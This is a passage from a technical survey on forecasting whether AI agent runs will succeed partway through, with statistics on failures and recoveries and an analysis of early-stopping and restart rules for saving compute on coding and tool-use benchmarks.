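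The Precog-RM benchmarks do not include software repair, and the coding monitors had no labelled attempts at the task in question, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the examples and how much from the tasks. The Latent Programming Horizons runs would allow a direct test because they include ten attempts at each task. A researcher could use some of the attempts as labelled examples and predict the outcomes of the rest at turns 5, 10 and 20. An AUROC that stayed near 0.5 would suggest that early coding steps contain little usable information about the outcome, while a large rise would mean that the earlier monitors lacked the right examples.

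Precog-RM also needs at least one success and one failure on each task before it can predict anything, and a few attempts at a very easy or very hard task often won't include both. Reinforcement learning routinely produces such examples, but an evaluator who planned to attempt each task once would first have to run it to completion several times.

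## How often promising runs fail and poor ones recover

The share of promising runs that fail helps someone decide whether to trust a good forecast, while the share of failed runs that once looked promising measures how many failures an early check would have missed. Both rates count the runs that looked promising and then failed, but they divide that count by different totals, so one can be small while the other is large.

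### What even a perfect forecaster would show

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts with a pass rate of 50 per cent, and an observer always knows the exact chance of success, q_t. Suppose also that q_t moves in steps too small to skip over a value. All 500 successful runs must then pass through 0.8 before reaching 1. Since the forecast is exact, 80 per cent of the runs that reach 0.8 succeed, so 625 runs reach it and 125 of those fail. If reaching 0.8 counts as promising, 20 per cent of promising runs fail (125 of 625), and 25 per cent of failed runs were once promising (125 of 500).

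In general, if runs start at q_0, a fraction q_0/a of them reach the level a, and 1 − a of those fail. Failed runs make up 1 − q_0 of the total, so

share of failed runs that once reached a = (q_0/a)(1 − a)/(1 − q_0).

Of the promising runs, those that reach level a, a share of 1 − a fail, whatever the agent's pass rate. The share of failed runs that once looked promising depends heavily on the pass rate. With a level of 0.8, 6 per cent of failed runs would once have looked promising if the agent's pass rate is 20 per cent, and 75 per cent would have if its pass rate is 75 per cent. For an agent with a 90 per cent pass rate, 47 per cent of failed runs would at some point have reached 0.95. A strong agent's failures will therefore often have looked like near-certain successes, which is not by itself evidence that the signal is bad.

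Swapping success and failure gives the equivalent for recoveries:

share of successful runs that once fell to b = [b/(1 − b)] · [(1 − q_0)/q_0].

At a pass rate of 50 per cent, the predicted chance of success would have fallen to 0.2 at some point in a quarter of successful runs, compared with fewer than 3 per cent at a pass rate of 90 per cent.

A run's real chance of success sometimes jumps, as in the matplotlib run that became hopeless in a single step. A run that jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 skips 0.8 and then fails only 5 per cent of the time. Jumps therefore lower both rates, so the formulas give upper limits. The limits also apply to a benchmark of mixed tasks, with the overall pass rate as q_0, because learning which task the agent has been given is just another jump. A signal with more reversals than the limit is miscalibrated, but having fewer doesn't prove that a signal is good, since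 one that never reached 0.8 would have none.

### EarlyEval's wrong forecasts

EarlyEval is useful for measuring reversals because it commits to one forecast per run, and Shi and colleagues tested it on recorded runs with known outcomes. It uses two classifiers, one trained to predict success and the other to predict failure. Each is a series of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The classifiers use about 500 features of the run so far, such as the timing of the first edit, stretches without progress, the types of error seen, and compressed word counts from the task, the commands and the feedback. On SWE-bench Verified, the features also include the overlap between the agent's work and the reference solution.

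Each training run supplies one example per prefix, labelled with the run's final outcome and weighted so that long runs count no more than short ones. A final correction adjusts the scores to match observed success rates. During a new run, EarlyEval recalculates both probabilities after every step and stops the run as soon as either reaches a threshold. If neither does, the run continues to its end.

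To test the system on unfamiliar agents, the researchers left out one agent at a time and trained on the rest. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that runs its loop and supplies its tools. On Terminal-Bench, they also ran one test that removed every training run sharing the test agent's model and another that removed every training run sharing its scaffold. The collections contained 7,805 runs from SWE-bench Verified, 6,757 from Terminal-Bench and 7,116 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks that require many software tools.

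Shi and colleagues report precision, which is the share of stopped runs whose forecast was right. Subtracting it from 100 per cent gives the share of promising runs that failed and the share of runs that looked hopeless but succeeded. The table also shows the share of all runs that each classifier stopped.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Predicted successes that failed | Stopped as successes | Predicted failures that succeeded | Stopped as failures |
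|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 11.7% | 50.0% | 12.6% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 6.1% | 20.4% | 3.3% | 14.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | 0.75 | 27.7% | 7.7% | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | 0.95 | 16.2% | 0.2% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen scaffold | 0.75 | 38.6% | 14.6% | 13.0% | 23.4% |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen scaffold | 0.95 | 34.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
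| Toolathlon | 0.75 | 18.8% | 1.6% | 10.4% | 50.0% |
| Toolathlon | 0.95 | none stopped | 0.0% | 1.4% | 16.3% |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong about at most 25 per cent of the runs it stopped at a threshold of 0.75 and at most 5 per cent of those it stopped at 0.95. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval's error rate is well below the first limit and slightly above the second when it predicts success. The error rate was still 6.5 per cent at a threshold of 0.97, where the limit is 3 per cent, so the classifier apparently mistakes some failures for successes however strict the threshold.

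On Terminal-Bench with an unseen scaffold, success forecasts were much too confident. The 34 per cent error at 0.95 comes from only about 40 stopped runs, but the 39 per cent error at 0.75 comes from nearly 1,000. Shi and colleagues suggest that the scaffold determines how actions and feedback follow one another, so an unfamiliar one disturbs the features the classifiers rely on. The stopping rule may add to the overconfidence. The correction makes the probabilities right on average over all prefixes, but a run stops at its first high forecast, which is more likely than average to be an overestimate.

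An error rate means little without the base rate. Shi and colleagues don't list overall pass rates, but their figures put bounds on them. On SWE-bench Verified at the 0.75 threshold, successes among the stopped runs make up about 48 per cent of all runs, and failures among them about 31 per cent. The pass rate was therefore between 48 and 69 per cent, and predicting success for every run would have been wrong 31 to 52 per cent of the time, far more often than EarlyEval was. On Terminal-Bench, the same calculation puts the pass rate between 12 and 67 per cent, so a success forecast that is right 66 per cent of the time may be much better than predicting success for every run, or no better.

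On SWE-bench Verified, at the 0.95 threshold, EarlyEval wrongly predicted success for about 1.2 per cent of all runs, or 2 to 4 per cent of failed runs. That is below the perfect forecaster's limit, mainly because EarlyEval predicted success for only a fifth of runs. Some of the wrongly predicted runs may not have got worse partway through, because EarlyEval can make this error simply when an agent fails a task that most other agents solve.

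Predictions of failure were more reliable than predictions of success. At 0.95, between 1.4 and 7.4 per cent of predicted failures succeeded, while 6.1 to 34.4 per cent of predicted successes failed. Part of the difference may come from base rates, since at least 45 per cent of Toolathlon runs failed. Another likely reason is that repeating the same failed edit is a visible sign of trouble, while the tests that determine success are hidden from both the agent and the monitor.

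### Passing tests and partial credit

An agent's own tests are a poor guide to whether its work will pass hidden tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents develop a program's features in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, only 52.7 per cent passed the hidden tests. The previous stage's result was more informative. Among stages with passing self-tests, 71 per cent succeeded when the previous stage had passed, compared with only 24.5 per cent when it had failed.

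*FeatureArc* also compared attempts at the same stage of the same task, which removes the effect of difficulty. Across 161 groups of such attempts, attempts with passing self-tests passed the hidden tests 52.9 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent for attempts with failing self-tests. Once the task and stage were known, an agent's final self-test result therefore added very little to a prediction of whether it would pass the hidden tests.

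Checkpoints chosen by the benchmark's designers are harder to misjudge, but an agent that reaches one is often still far from finishing. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives hacking agents a point for each milestone, such as recovering a password or getting initial access to a machine, because many runs reach several milestones without completing the challenge.

*CodeActionBench* (2026), in which agents write code to control robots, reports enough data to calculate how often attempts fail after making progress. Of 75 attempts by Claude Opus working through Claude Code, 34 completed the task, 34 reached at least one checkpoint but failed, and 7 reached none. Half of the attempts that made progress failed, and 83 per cent of the failures (34 of 41) had made progress. With a different scaffold, the figures were 45 and 79 per cent. Some checkpoints require only that the robot's arm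 reach the right position, so passing them is weak evidence that the attempt will succeed.

A run that passes its early steps is more likely to fail later when the task requires every step to pass. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents repeatedly extend their own code, and a run solves its task only if it gets full credit at every step. A step passed 70.2 per cent of the time after a passed step and 14.1 per cent of the time after a failed one. At 70.2 per cent per step, only about 17 per cent of runs that had passed every step so far would also pass the next five. A run that passes a step after failing one still can't solve its task, because a single failed step rules out a full solution.

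As the tasks went on, the share of runs that had passed every step so far fell from 34.9 to 9.0 per cent. If both figures cover the same set of runs, about three-quarters of those that were on track early later failed a step. Partial credit hides much of this decline, because the share passing the current step fell only from 40.7 to 27.8 per cent.

An agent's new work can also break earlier work that is still required. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives coding agents a chain of 20 requests on the same repository. On the last request, the models passed that request's tests in 84 to 94 per cent of the chains that could still be graded. Yet 29 to 55 per cent of those chains contained a failing test from an earlier request or from the original code. A monitor that checked only the latest tests would have rated many of these failed chains as promising.

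### Correct patches that later break

A promising run can fail because the agent never found a correct solution or because it found one and then broke it. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) distinguished these cases by saving the agent's patch after every step and running the official tests on each distinct version. The agent never saw the results, so the testing didn't affect its behaviour.

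Of the runs that reached a correct patch, between 1 and 8 per cent ended with an incorrect one, and a further 3 to 31 per cent broke the correct patch and then repaired it. The last column of the table shows how many failed runs had a correct patch at some point, calculated using the solve rates.

| Agent and benchmark | Runs solved | Runs with a correct patch that ended wrong | Failed runs that once had a correct patch |
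|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 43.8% | 1% | about 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 22.3% | 8% | about 2.5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 56.0% | 5% | about 7% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 48.0% | 8% | about 8% |

Kim and colleagues found a similar share using a looser standard. In 97 of 1,607 failed SWE-agent runs (6 per cent), the agent made an edit that shared more than half its tokens with the reference fix, then overwrote or corrupted it. Five of these edits were identical to the reference fix, and all five passed the official tests when the researchers resubmitted them.

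So a run nearly always succeeds once its patch is correct. In *FeatureArc*, runs that passed self-tests had only near-even odds of success. Together, these results suggest that when promising coding runs fail, it is mostly because a wrong patch was mistaken for a right one. The comparison is rough because the tasks and agents differ, but it implies that checking patches better would prevent more of these failures than stopping agents from editing correct code.

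### Why the outlook changes during a run

In web research, an early signal may describe a line of search that the agent soon abandons. *Last Step Matters* calls this path switching and detects it from phrases such as "let me try a different approach". The agent switched at least once in 86.8 per cent of runs on BrowseComp (an average of 8.5 switches per run), 69.7 per cent on the Chinese version (4.7) and 36.9 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam (1.3). The true numbers are probably higher, because the detector missed about a quarter of the switches that people found in a sample of 200 runs.

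In one example from *Last Step Matters*, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four searches as it changed its approach twice. On the next step, it opened the right person's biography and its confidence rose to 85 per cent. A rule that stopped runs with falling confidence could have stopped this one just before it found the answer.

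When runs were aligned by their last detected switch, the rank correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. The pattern held among questions of similar difficulty. However, steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, when confidence becomes more accurate anyway, so the switch may not explain the whole rise. These results help explain reversals, but they don't show how many runs with high confidence failed or how many failed runs had high confidence earlier.

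Agents also drift away from a workable plan after making some progress. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools that the agent had to find through a search function. A tool call counted as progress if it produced new information needed on some valid path to the answer. In 72.4 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3 per cent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, the agent made progress, then took an unhelpful step and never made progress again.

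Those percentages are shares of failed runs, so they don't show how often runs that make progress go on to fail. Combining them with the solve rates gives an estimate. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9 per cent of the tasks, and about 35 per cent of its runs made progress and then drifted. Every successful run also made progress, so about 40 per cent of the runs that made progress failed, compared with 48 per cent of all runs. A first useful tool call therefore barely improved the chance of success, which is unsurprising for tasks that need at least five such calls.

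Liu and colleagues also report "weak recovery" in 3.0 per cent of failures across four models. These runs resumed progress after an unhelpful step but still failed. The figure is not a recovery rate, because it leaves out every run that recovered and succeeded.

The drift often came from choosing the wrong tool among those the agent already knew. For 78 per cent of the unhelpful calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have advanced the task. It tended to pick tools from its most recent searches, but the useful one had often appeared earlier. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that planning errors and forgotten information became more prominent among failures as tasks got longer. These results cover the causes of failure rather than how often promising runs fail or poor ones recover.

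Errors also tend to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used human labels for each step of software and computer-use runs. A step counted as wrong if it changed the state of the task, was mistaken on the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. In software tasks, 40.4 per cent of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0 per cent of those that followed a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 per cent.

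Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely, but differences between runs could produce much of the same pattern. Suppose 5 per cent of runs get 45 per cent of their steps wrong, the others get 1 per cent wrong, and no error causes another. Across all runs, the next step would still be wrong 32 per cent of the time after a wrong step and only 2 per cent after a correct one, because most wrong steps would come from the error-prone runs.

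Comparisons that hold the task fixed give better evidence that one error makes another more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which collects results from several studies, cites repeated Toolathlon runs in which a departure from the usual sequence of tool calls raised the chance of another departure by 22.7 percentage points, after controlling for model and task. This effect is large, though much smaller than a thirteenfold increase would suggest, and a departure is not necessarily a mistake.

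Failed runs can look healthy even after an error. Rahman and colleagues found that about 84 per cent of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that the annotators labelled correct. A monitor that checked only the latest step would have missed the problem in most of those runs.

### How often agents recover

Recovery rates vary enormously between studies because each defines trouble and recovery differently. Rahman and colleagues count a run as recovered if it solves the task after a wrong step. *Failure as a Process* (2026) checked the successful runs of command-line coding agents for any error. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on another agent's runs, then checked whether the failure they were looking for had appeared before the model's own successes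 on Terminal-Bench.

Other studies measure recovery rather than the final outcome. *GTAGym* (2026) follows agents in a video game for ten decisions after their first error. *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents after an error has occurred and tests whether they recover completely. *TraceML* (2026) looks at long machine-learning projects in which an agent's score falls below its earlier best. The last two columns of the table show the chance of recovery and the share of successes that required a recovery.

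| Study | Sign of trouble | What counts as recovery | Troubled cases that recovered | Successful runs that had been in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, software | wrong step | task solved | 72–76% | 44% |
| Rahman and colleagues, computer use | wrong step | task solved | 16–19% | 23% |
| *Failure as a Process* | any error | task solved | not given | 71% |
| Dang and colleagues | failure appears | task solved | not given | 74% |
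| *GTAGym* | first error | progress resumes within ten decisions | 32% | not given |
| *SecondChance* | existing error | complete recovery without help | 16% for the best model | not given |
| *TraceML* | score below earlier best | score climbs back | 89% for Codex | not given |

In Dang and colleagues' study, 82 of the 111 successful runs (74 per cent) by the version of their model that solved the most tasks had recovered from trouble. This percentage is not the chance that a run in trouble will recover, because the calculation leaves out failed runs. It would still be 74 per cent if another 1,000 runs had met the same trouble and failed.

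Feedback from the environment probably explains much of the gap in recovery rates between software and computer-use agents. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76 per cent of cases but usually solved the task anyway, because a failing test or error message exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often but had fewer ways to confirm a fix. Within each domain, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. Software agents recovered 76 per cent of the time in both cases, while computer-use agents recovered 18 per cent of the time when they noticed the mistake and 16 per cent when they didn't.

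*Failure as a Process* reports that the agent acted on at least one error signal in 92 per cent of successful runs, compared with 37 per cent of failed runs. This does not necessarily contradict Rahman and colleagues, who measured whether the agent acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning, because an agent can admit a mistake and then do nothing useful about it. The comparison may also favour the successful runs, because *Failure as a Process* counted responses only until recovery became impossible, which gave some failed runs little time to respond.

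*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a coding agent that recovered from a faulty assumption after its own check failed. The agent had assumed that a software library treated version 5.4 as equal to version 5.4.0, and it corrected this before the patch depended on it. Overall, the number of such faulty claims was a weak sign of failure, because it mostly reflected how much the agent had reasoned.

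Agents can recover from every error in a run and still fail the task. Among 727 runs with errors in *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents succeeded in 60.0 per cent of those where they recovered from every error, 18.0 per cent where they recovered from only some, and 20.6 per cent where they recovered from none. Recovery from one error is therefore little reason for optimism if another remains.

In *SecondChance*, 40 of the 84 successful continuations on AppWorld left the original error in place. The error may not have affected what the benchmark checked, or the check may have missed real damage. Either way, a monitor that predicted failure whenever an error went unrepaired would have been wrong about nearly half of the successes.

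In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, stopping each one at its first wrong step would have lost 44 per cent of the successful software runs and 23 per cent of the successful computer-use runs, because those runs went wrong before they succeeded.

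## Rules for stopping a run early

The simplest stopping rule ends a run when its failure score reaches a fixed threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures, but it also stops more runs that would have succeeded (false kills). In a live system, no one can see whether a stopped run would have succeeded, so researchers measure the false-kill rate by replaying recorded runs whose outcomes they already know.

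Wang and colleagues did this for their coding monitor on 500 SWE-bench Verified runs by Qwen3.6-27B, of which 333 succeeded and 167 failed. Their published percentages give the following counts.

| Target false-kill rate | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51 of 167 | 16 of 333 | 20.4% |
| 10% | 76 of 167 | 33 of 333 | 28.0% |
| 25% | 114 of 167 | 80 of 333 | 49.0% |

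About one in four of the runs stopped at the strictest setting would have succeeded, compared with 41 per cent at the loosest.

### Why repeated checks add up

A monitor usually checks a run many times, and a single alarm ends it. Ruan and colleagues give the simplest example, with two checks that each let 98 per cent of successful runs continue. Together, they let 98 per cent continue if they stop the same successful runs, but only 96 per cent if they stop different ones. With six such checks, the share could be between 88 and 98 per cent, and with 20 it could be as low as 60 per cent. The error rates of the separate checks can't narrow this range, because they don't show how often the checks stop the same successful runs.

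The remedy is to control the error rate for whole runs. *E-valuator* (2025) does this with a sequential hypothesis test, which presumes that a run will succeed until its scores make that implausible. The test updates a statistic M_t at each step and raises an alarm if M_t exceeds a limit. A standard choice for such a statistic is the likelihood ratio:

M_t = P(scores so far | run fails) / P(scores so far | run succeeds).

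Among successful runs, this ratio averages 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, the share of them in which it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Stopping a run when the ratio reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-kill rate to at most 5 per cent, however many checks there are. The guarantee is exact only if the two probabilities in the ratio are exact, and in practice they are estimates from past runs.

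### The probe cascade

Ruan and colleagues use six gates, one after each of the first six rounds. Each gate compares the failure score from that round's linear probe with a threshold of its own. A run continues to the end only if it passes every gate. The user chooses the share of successful runs that must pass all six gates, such as 90 or 95 per cent.

The researchers split the tasks, using 20 per cent to set the thresholds, 20 per cent to decide how strict each gate should be, and 60 per cent for testing.

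To set a gate's threshold, they take the successful runs still going at that round and find the lowest threshold that lets enough of them through. If 98 of 100 successful runs pass, the true pass rate may well be below 98 per cent, so they use the Clopper–Pearson lower bound to decide whether enough pass. This bound is the true pass rate at which 98 or more of 100 runs would pass only 5 per cent of the time, computed from the exact binomial distribution. Here it is 93.8 per cent, so the threshold would meet a requirement of 90 per cent but not 95 per cent.

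The researchers then search for the best combination of requirements. Each gate can have a requirement of 85, 90, 95, 98, 99 or 100 per cent, where 100 turns the gate off. With six gates, that gives 46,656 combinations. The researchers simulate all of them on the second group of tasks and consider only those that exceed the user's overall target by at least two percentage points. Of these, they keep the one that saves the most tokens.

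The two-point margin is there because the best of 46,656 combinations will have done well partly by chance. The researchers repeated the whole procedure 20 times with different splits for one model on TextCraft, the crafting game. Without the margin, the chosen cascade missed its target on the test tasks in 6 to 12 of the 20 repetitions, depending on the target, compared with 1 to 4 when the margin was used.

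The table shows the share of generated tokens saved, compared with the best rule that used only one gate.

| Environment and model | One gate, 90% target | Cascade, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1% | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2% | 35.9% | 20.6% |
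| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8% | 24.7% | 13.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |

The cascade helps most when the probes become accurate late in the episode, as with Llama-3.2-3B on WebShop, because the search can turn off the early gates and assign all the risk to later ones.

A third rule, with the same strictness at every gate, saved at most 8.3 per cent and often nothing. The comparison is probably harsh on this rule, which might have done better with more data. With around 114 successful runs, as in the researchers' splits, the Clopper–Pearson bound can't exceed 97.4 per cent, so requiring 98 or 99 per cent turns a gate off. The uniform rule could therefore use only six fairly loose gates or none at all.

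When successes are scarce, the cascade saves very little. In the ALFWorld household simulation, Qwen3-1.7B succeeded in 106 of 477 attempts, and the cascade saved 2.4 per cent at the 95 per cent target.

### What a guarantee costs

The search and its margin make the cascade likely to meet its target, but they don't prove that it will. To prove it, the researchers freeze the chosen cascade, test it once on successful runs that weren't used to build it, and compute the Clopper–Pearson bound for the whole cascade. If the bound falls short of the target, the cascade stops no runs.

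The best possible result is that all n successful runs survive. If the true survival rate is ρ, the chance of this is ρⁿ. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that n runs can certify:

ρ = 0.05^(1/n).

If a cascade of probes stops none of 59 runs that would have succeeded, we can be 95 per cent confident that it keeps at least 95 per cent of such runs. Showing at the same confidence that it keeps at least 98 per cent takes 149 successful runs with none stopped, and 99 per cent takes 299, however good the probes are. If the cascade wrongly stops even one run in the sample, the last figure rises to 473. A cascade that saves any compute will usually stop a few successful runs. In a sample of 299, it can stop at most eight if we are to show that it keeps at least 95 per cent.

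An agent that succeeds half the time needs about 600 complete runs to produce 299 successes. At one to two dollars per run on SWE-bench Verified, that is $600 to $1,200. If the cascade saves 20 per cent of the cost of each later run, it takes 3,000 more runs to recover this initial cost, though a team's existing logs would reduce it. The certificate covers only the same agent on the same mix of tasks. The binomial calculation treats the runs as independent, but eight attempts at one task are not independent, so the data requirement is probably higher.

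### StopLoss

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) handle repeated checks more simply in *StopLoss*. They built a monitor for coding agents by fine-tuning five copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on finished runs by GPT models. The training examples are 61,315 short windows from 4,867 tasks. Each window contains the step number and the agent's last three actions with their results.

All the labels come from the run's final outcome. Every window from a failed run is labeled "abort". In a successful run, windows from the last two steps are labeled "deliver" and earlier ones "continue". Many of these labels are misleading, as with other labels based on a single outcome. To score a new window, each of the five copies of the model computes the probability of "abort" relative to the other two words, and the monitor averages the results. Each check takes little compute because the copies don't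 have to generate any text.

The monitor checks a run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, and stops it if any score reaches the threshold. Liang and colleagues therefore replayed successful runs and set the threshold using the highest score from each, so that each run counts once however many checks it goes through. With 90 successful runs and a limit of 5 per cent, the monitor may stop at most four of them, so the threshold sits just above the fifth-highest of these scores.

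They tested the monitor by replaying complete runs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 425 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 213 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. For comparison, they had larger language models judge the same windows and estimate the chance of failure, using three GPT models for Luna's runs and three Claude models for Sonnet's. The main measure is

cost per retained solve = (agent cost until each run stops or ends + monitoring cost) / successful runs that reached their end.

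The net saving in the table is the share of the agent's original cost that stopping avoided, minus the cost of monitoring. It can be calculated from the published figures in the other columns.

| Agent and benchmark | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Net saving | Change in cost per solve | Change with the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, Verified | 99.0% | 5.0% | 5.4% | −4.5% | +8.4% |
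| Sonnet, Verified | 100.0% | 0.0% | −0.2% | +0.2% | +10.3% |
| Luna, Pro | 72.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | −24.2% | 0.0% |
| Sonnet, Pro | 91.6% | 19.8% | 36.4% | −30.6% | −29.0% |

The monitor comes out ahead of the judges because it costs less. Among windows at similar levels of spending, its AUROC was only 0.56 to 0.62, and most judges scored slightly higher. But one check by the monitor cost about $0.00024, and a check by a judge cost 8 to 326 times as much. Checking Luna's Verified runs with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs. A judge that read each run once or twice, instead of every three steps, would probably compare better.

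### When stopping pays

Suppose that running every task to the end costs C and produces S successes. A stopping rule avoids a share g of the cost, adds monitoring worth a share m, and kills a share k of the successes. The new cost is (1 − g + m)C and the new number of successes is (1 − k)S, so the cost per solve changes by a factor of

(1 − g + m) / (1 − k).

This is below 1 only when g − m > k, meaning that the share of cost avoided, minus the cost of monitoring, exceeds the share of successes lost.

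Using Claude Opus 5, the most accurate judge in the study, to stop Sonnet's Verified runs early raised the cost per solve by about a third, despite an AUROC of 0.747. Stopping early avoided 16.0 per cent of the original cost, but monitoring added 44.9 per cent and the rule lost 4.3 per cent of the successes. The cost per solve was therefore (1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / 0.957, or 1.35, times the cost without the rule.

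StopLoss passes the test on Luna's Pro runs, with a net cost saving of 45.3 per cent against a 27.8 per cent loss of successes. This multiplies the cost per solve by 0.547 / 0.722, or 0.758, which is the 24 per cent reduction in the table. But only 104 of the 144 successes survived. For each solve it lost, the rule saved 1.63 times the average cost of a solve (45.3 / 27.8). The complete runs cost about $23.50 in total, judging from the paper's calculations with higher monitoring prices, so the rule saved about 27 cents per lost bug fix, an exchange few developers would accept.

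Cost per solve can make aggressive stopping look good because it values a lost solve at only the average cost of a solve. Wang and colleagues' monitor lowers cost per solve by about 16 per cent at its strictest setting and 33 per cent at its loosest, even though the loosest setting loses 64 more solves. The measure suits a team that has more tasks than money and can spend the savings on equally valuable tasks. It is the wrong measure for anyone who needs particular tasks solved. A better rule for them is to stop runs only if the money saved per lost solve exceeds the value of a solve.

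By that standard, the judges look better on Sonnet's Pro runs. For each solve it lost, StopLoss saved about 4.3 times the average cost of a solve. Claude Opus 5 saved about 6.4 times the average cost for each lost solve and kept 95.3 per cent of the successes, although its 26.5 per cent reduction in cost per solve was slightly smaller than StopLoss's.

StopLoss saved little or nothing on Verified. In Luna's runs, it stopped six of 119 failures and three of 306 successes. When the researchers included the tasks they had set aside, it stopped eight failures, three of which accounted for 66 per cent of the cost avoided. Savings that depend on so few runs could easily change with another sample. In Sonnet's runs, no score reached the threshold, so monitoring only added to the cost.

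The threshold also performed very differently on the two benchmarks. Liang and colleagues set it to stop at most 5 per cent of Luna's successful runs, but it stopped 1.0 per cent on Verified and 27.8 per cent on Pro. Calibrating on only 90 runs can't explain the higher figure, since chance alone would rarely push the true rate above 10 per cent. They note that successful runs are longer on Pro, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13, which gives the monitor more chances to raise an alarm. But this adds only one check to the typical run, so a change in the scores themselves probably matters more. Sonnet's calibration runs included 25 from Pro, and the threshold stopped 8.4 per cent of its successful runs on Pro. A threshold needs to be calibrated on successful runs from the benchmark where it will be used.

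Other systems are designed to satisfy the rule by making m or k very small. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors that take microseconds per step and are trained only on healthy runs. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, they detected 71 per cent of failures, over twice the share that Wang and colleagues' monitor stopped at the same false-alarm rate. The runs came mostly from small models, and the failures included loops and repeated tool errors, which are easier to detect than a wrong patch.

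*EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues) used experience from earlier runs to end patch generation and selection sooner, and cut total costs on SWE-bench Verified by 19 to 55 per cent. Savings of this kind need not reduce the number of successes, because a run that already has a correct patch can stop without failing.

A run costs least when it is stopped before the first step. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, added a check at the start of each run to refuse impossible tasks. The check refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and no feasible ones. The 20 refusals together cost less than one average task, while each of the seven impossible tasks it missed cost 2.8 times the average.

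A stopping rule doesn't have to use a trained score. *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops an agent after a dangerous action, a stage of very poor work, or 16 observations without progress towards the next milestone. In replayed runs, these rules avoided 17.7 per cent of steps on ToolSandbox, a tool-use benchmark, and 8.4 per cent on 39 SWE-bench Pro tasks. Steps avoided are only a rough measure of g, and whether the stops were worthwhile also depends on how many runs they ended that would have succeeded.

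### Restarting after an alarm

Stopping a run early cannot increase the number of successes unless the task is attempted again. Wang and colleagues have the same agent try again after a run is stopped.

The FailFast monitor reads the bug report and the last eight steps. It combines an estimate of final success, an estimate of how many of the failing tests now pass, and the share of the step budget already used. It raises no alarm in the first 20 of 100 steps, where its scores are noisy, and after that it raises one only after several high scores, either in total or in a row. At a target false-kill rate of 5 per cent, it saved 14.6 to 20.4 per cent of tokens across four agents, although its training data came from only one of them. A rule that used only the step count saved 10.0 to 12.0 per cent, so more than half of the saving would be available without looking at what the agent did.

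The researchers chose the thresholds using predictions on the same runs they used for evaluation, but setting them on separate tasks gave nearly identical results. However, all the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, and the StopLoss results suggest the false-kill rate could be quite different on another benchmark.

Restarting stopped runs from scratch barely helped Qwen3.6-27B. At the 25 per cent setting, the monitor stopped 80 runs that would have succeeded and 114 that would have failed. Fresh attempts solved 23 of the 114 but failed on 22 of the 80. Overall, stopping and restarting gained one solve in 500 runs and used 18.2 per cent more tokens than running every task once.

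RestartSmart, the second half of the system, gives the new attempt access to the old one's code changes. The new agent sees none of the earlier conversation, because agents given written summaries tended to repeat the same mistakes. It starts with the original code and a command that shows, applies or removes the old changes, along with a warning that they may be wrong. With this help, the new attempts solved 33 of the 114 and failed on only 7 of the 80. The success rate rose from 66.6 to 71.8 per cent, and token use rose by 43.8 per cent.

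Part of the extra cost comes from the delay between the alarm and the restart. The system lets the agent make its next edit, then waits for five steps without another edit, so that the new attempt doesn't inherit half-finished work. When the researchers stopped runs at the alarm instead, the share they lost of runs that would have succeeded rose from 8.8 to 18.8 per cent. The other two agents they tested also gained from RestartSmart, by 3 to 4 percentage points, but its advantage over a restart from scratch wasn't statistically significant for either agent.

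### Intervening without stopping

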